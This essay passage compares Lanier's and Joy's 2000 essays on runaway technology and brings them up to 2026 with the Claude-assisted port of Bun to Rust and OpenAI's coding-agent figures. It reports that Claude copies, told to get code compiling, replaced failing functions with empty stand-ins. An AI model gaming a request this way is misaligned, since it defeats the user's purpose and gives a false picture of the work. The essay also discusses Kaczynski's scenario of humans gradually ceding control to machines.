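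Lanier and Joy disagree about how good software must be before it is dangerous. Lanier jokes that a Windows crash will save humanity from the robots, who will linger pathetically and beg us to reboot them. This would work only if machines stop when they fail. Joy worries about machines that keep running and do the wrong thing, and a program can be capable of acting on a large scale long before it is reliable enough to trust.

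Bad design can make a runaway program more harmful, as happened in Joy's own field in 1988. A graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to spread quietly through computers on the Internet. He misjudged how often it should copy itself, and it overwhelmed thousands of machines, many of them running Berkeley Unix. Bad software would also weaken defenses, including Kurzweil's secure server for molecular machines.

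But poor design is only dangerous in a machine that already works fairly well, and in 2000 Lanier had good reason to doubt that anyone could build a robot that copies itself at all. Lanier does make Joy's prediction sound more imminent than it was, dating the autonomous machines to perhaps 2020 when Joy wrote 2030.

Lanier extends his argument to biology, where it is weaker. He says an engineered epidemic, such as one aimed at a single race, would require strong and cheap software to model the changes to DNA. He expected biotechnology to face decades of software trouble instead, with each laboratory's data in its own format and sleep-deprived researchers moving it between programs. This is a fair reply to part of Joy's plague scenario, because a disease that kills selectively is hard to design and requires predicting what a genetic change does in a human body.

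A germ needs no software to spread, though, and an attacker who copies a known pathogen, such as the naturally evolved 1918 influenza virus, has little to design. Lanier's own example of biological speed is germs becoming resistant to antibiotics, so a released pathogen could keep improving after its maker had stopped working on it. His second nanobot future has the same weakness, because if natural nanobots are germs, they do a great deal of harm in far less than millions of years. Lanier answers the fear of a cheap, precisely targeted plague, at least while modeling remains difficult, but not the fear of a crude one, for which the main obstacles are materials and laboratory skill.

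### Software that writes software

Lanier wrote that computers would not become "virtuoso engineers" if the previous half century was any guide to the next. About 26 years later, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code do a large amount of engineering.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. With Sumner supervising, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time translated it in 11 days, for around $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year and could have improved nothing else in that time, so the team would never have done it.

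This is lock-in as Lanier described it, and Sumner says that until very recently the choice of language was a "one-way decision" for such a project. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who responded that languages used to be lock-in and "they're increasingly not so". Sumner has an interest in the story because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But Willison (2026) found the Rust version in his own computer's copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

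Lanier's idea of a neural network rewriting its own operating system also seems less fanciful now. Sumner used Claude Code, which runs on Bun, to port Bun, so a neural network rewrote software underneath the tool it was working through. Bun isn't an operating system, though, and the Claude model itself runs on servers elsewhere.

The task suited a machine unusually well, because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite of more than a million checks could catch most differences. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, which shows that ordinary code is still brittle in the way Lanier meant. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust removed a safety check from the released version, as designed, along with a necessary step that the programmer had written inside the check.

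OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

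Lanier predicted that computers would not become capable engineers, and he was wrong. His planet of helpdesks has not arrived either, and among the tasks AI agents do best is monitoring running systems, which is much of what a helpdesk does. Lock-in is weaker than he supposed, at least where good tests exist.

Lanier was right that faster hardware would not be enough. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and researchers have since made several in designing and training neural networks. Kurzweil was right to put his hopes in self-organizing methods, but language models learned mainly from human writing and code, with little of the region-by-region copying of the brain that he expected.

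Machines still depend on people, too, as in Lanier's third nanobot future, but OpenAI's figures suggest that this dependence is shrinking quickly. People are needed partly to correct the machines. Early in the Bun port, copies of Claude interfered with each other's unfinished work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions. They could rewrite half a million lines and still satisfy a request in a way that defeated its purpose. That behavior fits Joy's inference from bad software better than Lanier's.

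## Inevitability, responsibility and inequality in the two essays

Lanier expected the machines to fail, but he was still worried about the people who believed in them. The first four beliefs of cybernetic totalism explain why:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is a side effect that doesn't matter.
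4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the single best description of all creativity and culture.

"Cybernetic" comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared steering a ship to the feedback in a thermostat. Lanier calls this one of the most powerful metaphors ever expressed and objects only to treating it as the only one. He argues that we can't even build computers that behave like the ideal computers in the theory. He also doubts that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater, because what counts as computing depends on the culture that uses the machine. He disputes the fourth belief by siding with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that evolution tends toward diversity and was never directed toward producing humans.

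Kevin Kelly replied to Lanier, in a comment Cave quotes, that almost anything we imagine as computer code "will yield up new insights". Lanier had already granted that this metaphor was useful and had praised the "luminous insights" of Darwinian psychology, but he was asking whether the metaphor leaves anything out.

### Making software look clever

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Lanier objects that a computer can also pass because the human has become less intelligent, and he thinks this happens on a small scale whenever people put up with bad software. "We make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart," he writes. He gives the example of Americans who borrow money they don't need because the programs that rate their credit reward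 borrowing.

People do adapt to credit ratings, as they once did to bank managers. Lanier also cites an epidemic of bankruptcies during a boom as evidence that the ratings don't work, a point he repeated in a later interview with The Sun. This argument is weaker, because lenders who can rank borrowers correctly may use the ranking to lend to riskier people, which leads to more bankruptcies.

His other example was Microsoft Word, which kept capitalizing the "i" when he tried to shorten "tele-immersion" to "tele-i". He told Cave that programmers were sacrificing users to a fantasy in which computers turn into creatures.

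Rodney Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, accepted that people may well be getting dumber to accommodate bad software. But he rightly pointed out that a flaw in Turing's test wouldn't show that intelligent machines are impossible, and Kurzweil (2002) agreed in *Review of Flesh and Machines*. Lanier had also offered a more modest reading, in which his argument shows only that it is better not to believe in AI, because believers tolerate worse software. Brooks's objection doesn't refute that claim.

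Lanier's boldest claim is that, as far as anyone can know, an intelligent machine is the same as a person putting up with a bad program. That could be true only where a person's impression is the whole test. Bun's test suite, by contrast, has a million checks, and nobody relaxed them to make Claude look clever. Lanier's suspicion that people lower their standards to make a program seem intelligent is still reasonable about conversation, where the judge may be lonely, impressed or in a hurry.

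### The circle of empathy

Lanier imagines that each of us draws a circle around the beings we think deserve empathy, respect and rights. He leaves computers outside his circle. He recalls Dennett arguing in their debates that experience is an illusion that arises because one part of the machine has to model the rest. Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience. He doesn't claim to have proved anything about computers, and says that where we place the circle is "ultimately a matter of faith".

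In a comment that Kurzweil quotes, Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean". Searle, the philosopher who was with Joy in the hotel bar, holds that running a program can't by itself produce understanding or consciousness, because these depend on the physical powers of the brain. The label only half fits Lanier, who shares Searle's conviction that experience is more than computation but says he has no argument that settles the matter, as Searle thinks he does.

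Brooks argues that we are machines because our bodies are collections of molecules that follow rules. Since we have emotions, at least one kind of machine can have them. He imagines building an exact copy of a person and gradually replacing its materials with silicon and steel, and he sees no reason in principle why the emotions should disappear in the process.

Kurzweil asks Lanier a similar question. Computers can already emulate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of them, in great detail. Would Lanier put neurons inside the circle, and if so, where between one neuron and a whole brain would he stop? But Kurzweil also says that no device could detect consciousness unless someone had built philosophical assumptions into it. Even if an emulation matched everything a neuron does, he couldn't tell from that whether it had any experience. He agrees with Lanier that consciousness is the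 most important question about what exists, but neither of them has a way to answer it.

Brooks concedes that the dispute comes down to "core sets of unshakable beliefs". He can see his own children as machines when he forces himself to, but he loves them unconditionally and treats them as something else. This is close to what Lanier calls faith.

Faith leaves Lanier with a practical problem. He told The Sun that he won't eat squid, and that he decides which animals belong in his circle by spending time around each species and seeing how he feels. A $100 robotic doll has a fair chance of passing that test. Brooks describes an engineer, Jim Lynch, who had worked for months on such a doll and had designed its electronics himself. When a prototype on his desk began crying for its bottle one day, Lynch hurried off to find one.

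Lanier warned in the manifesto that people are hopeless judges of minds unlike their own, and told anyone who doubted this to visit a dog show. Lynch's behavior supports the warning but counts against Lanier's method. In the interview, Lanier also suggested a "demilitarized zone" for beings whose status people dispute, and was willing to put computers there out of respect for his colleagues. I think this is a better answer than his original refusal, since nobody in this debate can say how we would determine their status.

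### What each of them thought was inevitable

Joy, Lanier and Kurzweil all deny that the future is fixed, but they disagree about which part of it can change. Joy accepts the forecasts but doesn't believe it is already too late to change course. He writes that we are entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes" and that the last chance to change course is approaching fast.

Kurzweil writes that no particular story of the 21st century is inevitable. But he thinks evolution, in which he includes technology, will continue to accelerate, and he gives dates for when machine intelligence will dominate. He therefore treats the machines' arrival as settled and how much people suffer or benefit from them as open, whereas Joy wanted a choice about whether they arrive at all.

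Lanier expects huge and sudden changes too, but he says that whatever happens "will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". He calls treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". In his software examples, designers who expect computers to become creatures write programs that make decisions for users, and users learn to defer to the programs.

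In a reply that McCarty quotes, Dennett noticed a tension in Lanier's essay between the claim that the totalists are hopelessly wrong and the claim that we must refuse to follow them because they might succeed. He thought the best reading was that their dream is impossible, but that if we take them seriously we will end up creating something else that is evil.

The Kaczynski passage that troubled Joy is surprisingly close to this. In it, Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without the machines seizing power or people deliberately handing it over. Eventually the system would become too complicated for humans to run, and they would depend on it so heavily that turning it off would be suicide.

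Lanier and Kaczynski both think that people could lose control by deferring to machines. In Kaczynski's scenario, people defer because the machines make good decisions, whereas Lanier worries about people deferring to machines that make bad ones. Better design and some self-respect would solve much of the problem Lanier describes. But in Kaczynski's scenario, each step is sensible for the person who takes it, and anyone who refuses is at a disadvantage. His scenario is the more worrying one if machines are capable.

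Lanier's emphasis on individuals is also hard to reconcile with lock-in. If early design choices bind everyone who comes later, most people have little say over the technology they live with, and a few designers carry most of the responsibility. Lanier told The Sun that the inventors of email didn't have "sufficient paranoia about the dark side of human nature", and that spam was one result.

Some of the dangers Joy describes do not depend on what anyone believes about machines. A company that regards its AI as just a tool can still race its competitors, and an engineered germ would spread whether or not people believed in cybernetic totalism.

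### Two Hippocratic oaths

Joy and Lanier both wanted something like the Hippocratic oath for their profession. Joy's model was the physicist Hans Bethe, who helped build the first atomic bombs. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe called on all scientists to stop working on nuclear and other weapons of potential mass destruction. Joy's oath would therefore oblige scientists to refuse certain work and to report colleagues who did it.

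Lanier proposed his oath, which would oblige designers to serve the user, in the interview with Cave. He said that a doctor must put the current patient ahead of the future of medicine, but that computer scientists think it fine to pursue autonomous machines "at the expense of everyday users". "One-Half of a Manifesto" discusses Joy's fears but not his proposal to give up research. A few years later, Lanier told The Sun that he didn't want people to retreat from technology, because the alternative was "the cruelty of the past", and that he hoped change would be slow and voluntary.

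The two oaths can conflict. Suppose the user is a biologist who wants help with a dangerous virus. Lanier's oath, as he states it, requires the designer to put the biologist first, while Joy's requires the designer to refuse. AI companies now face this case. When Anthropic blocks requests about virology, it puts other people's safety ahead of the user. Lanier could add a duty to third parties, but he would then need to say which requests are too dangerous, and Joy never managed to say which research is. Joy's oath also has a gap, since a programmer could keep it while designing software that treats its users as fools.

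### The near-immortal rich

Lanier's own version of what he called the Terror was about inequality of wealth. He argued that computers make capitalism more efficient, so people can build in months fortunes that once took decades, and have the rest of their lives to build larger ones. Everyone may gain, but at different rates. If the largest fortunes grow by 10 percent a year and everyone else's wealth by 3 percent, the ratio between them grows about sevenfold in 30 years.

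Biotechnology turns this gap into a difference of species. Lanier supposes that the richest people might one day become nearly immortal. If software were good, designing and testing the necessary changes to the body would be cheap, but so would making the biological weapons that Joy feared. Lanier expects software to stay bad, which would protect humanity from those weapons but also make immortality so expensive that only the rich would have it. He adds that they could perhaps even keep it secret.

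Joy also worries about inequality, though more briefly. He writes that if we used genetic engineering to turn ourselves into "several separate and unequal species", we would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. The Kaczynski passage describes a harsher possibility, in which humans keep control of the machines but only a tiny elite holds it. Since nobody would need human labor, everyone else would be superfluous. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a kind one might keep them healthy and occupied, like domestic animals. Lanier's poor cannot afford a treatment, so a cheaper one would help them, but it would not help the people in Kaczynski's scenario, who have lost their bargaining power.

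Kurzweil's answer to Lanier was that prices fall. Information technologies quickly become almost free, he wrote, and he pointed to the mass of good information that had appeared on the web at no cost. His own growth rates show how much depends on what sets the price. Take a treatment that costs $1 million:

- If the price halves every year, at the pace he gives for processors, it falls below $1,000 in ten years, because 2^10 = 1,024.
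- If it halves every six years, at the pace he gives for programmers' productivity, the same fall takes 60 years.

Sixty years is a long wait for a treatment against aging, and many of those waiting would die before they could afford it.

Events so far fit both Joy's and Lanier's accounts. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. Editing genes is still expensive. Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment that edits a patient's own blood-forming cells, went on sale in the United States in 2023 at $2.2 million. Trials and manufacturing account for more of that price than bad software does, so Lanier was right about the expense but wrong about its main cause. Immortality remains speculative. In *Re*, an email to a discussion list, Du Pasquier (2002) reports that Dennett thought it a foolish fantasy to expect cell repair to bring physical immortality soon.

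### How readers paired the essays

Joy seems never to have answered Lanier in print, leaving others to compare the two essays. He isn't among the 13 people who replied on Edge. Termite (2005), in *The disbelievers*, asked an online forum how people had reacted to the essays. The answers mentioned Joy's article with Kurzweil on the 1918 flu but no reply to Lanier.

Cave gives the neatest summary, that Joy condemned science for what it could do and Lanier condemned it for failing to recognize what it can't do. This fairly summarizes the argument about software. But Cave also writes that the research of people like Moravec will "cause suffering for millions of people", whereas Lanier had said the ideology would do this if it became part of the software that runs society.

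Cave makes another, more important mistake when he describes the White Plague as a cloud of nanobot waste that Drexler calls gray goo. In Joy's essay, the plague is an engineered disease and gray goo is a separate danger. By merging them, Cave can write that software's failures may save Joy from both, although Lanier's argument is much weaker when applied to germs.

Harvey Blume, writing in The American Prospect, thought that most readers had missed Lanier's point because they haggled with him over practical matters and ignored his objection to any theory that claims to explain everything. Blume thought this objection set Lanier apart from Joy and the other people having second thoughts about computers. He is right that Joy has no such objection. Joy isn't a totalist himself, since he doubts that a person downloaded into a machine would still be human, but he treats this as one more danger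 and doesn't ask what kind of theory makes downloading seem plausible.

Blume is less fair to the other readers. Brooks, Kelly and Dennett all discussed the wider beliefs, though not always politely; Dennett told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism". Lanier had also invited readers to respond to his arguments separately, since he hoped they would judge his case against the runaway machines apart from his views on the first five beliefs.

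Joel Garreau's book *Radical Evolution* (2005) gave Joy and Lanier their best-known roles. It describes three futures, with Kurzweil as the guide to Heaven, Joy to Hell and Lanier to Prevail, in which people muddle through and choose their own course. Prevail is the future that wins favor, according to the abstract of *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, an article on the book.

The role suits the Lanier of the later interviews, who had decided that "pessimism is for wimps", better than the Lanier of the manifesto. In the manifesto, he warned that the century could become a madhouse run on the fantasies of the super-rich, and he gave no reason to think that ordinary people would have much say in it.

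### Drifting into dependence

Lanier has continued to argue against the first four beliefs. The Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, a profile from 2010, when he published *You Are Not a Gadget*, describes him as still warning of cybernetic totalism, and now also of the "hive mind". In 2023, after ChatGPT arrived, he argued in the *New Yorker* essay "There Is No A.I." that we should think of AI as a tool, not a creature. He described a language model as a way of combining many people's work, and wanted its makers to identify and pay those who contributed most to a result. This is his old argument about responsibility, except that it no longer depends on the software being bad.

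In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about the question in Kaczynski's passage. Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

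Kaczynski argues that people give up control one task at a time because the machine does each task better, so it can happen without anyone favoring surrender. Distinguishing between handing over tasks and handing over government therefore offers little protection if the tasks keep adding up. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research work between March and October, and the company has good reason to give them more of it. But the final stage he described, in which turning off the machines would amount to suicide, has not arrived. When export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, the people who relied on them had to manage without them, which was far from suicide. If he is right, each such interruption will be harder to bear than the one before.
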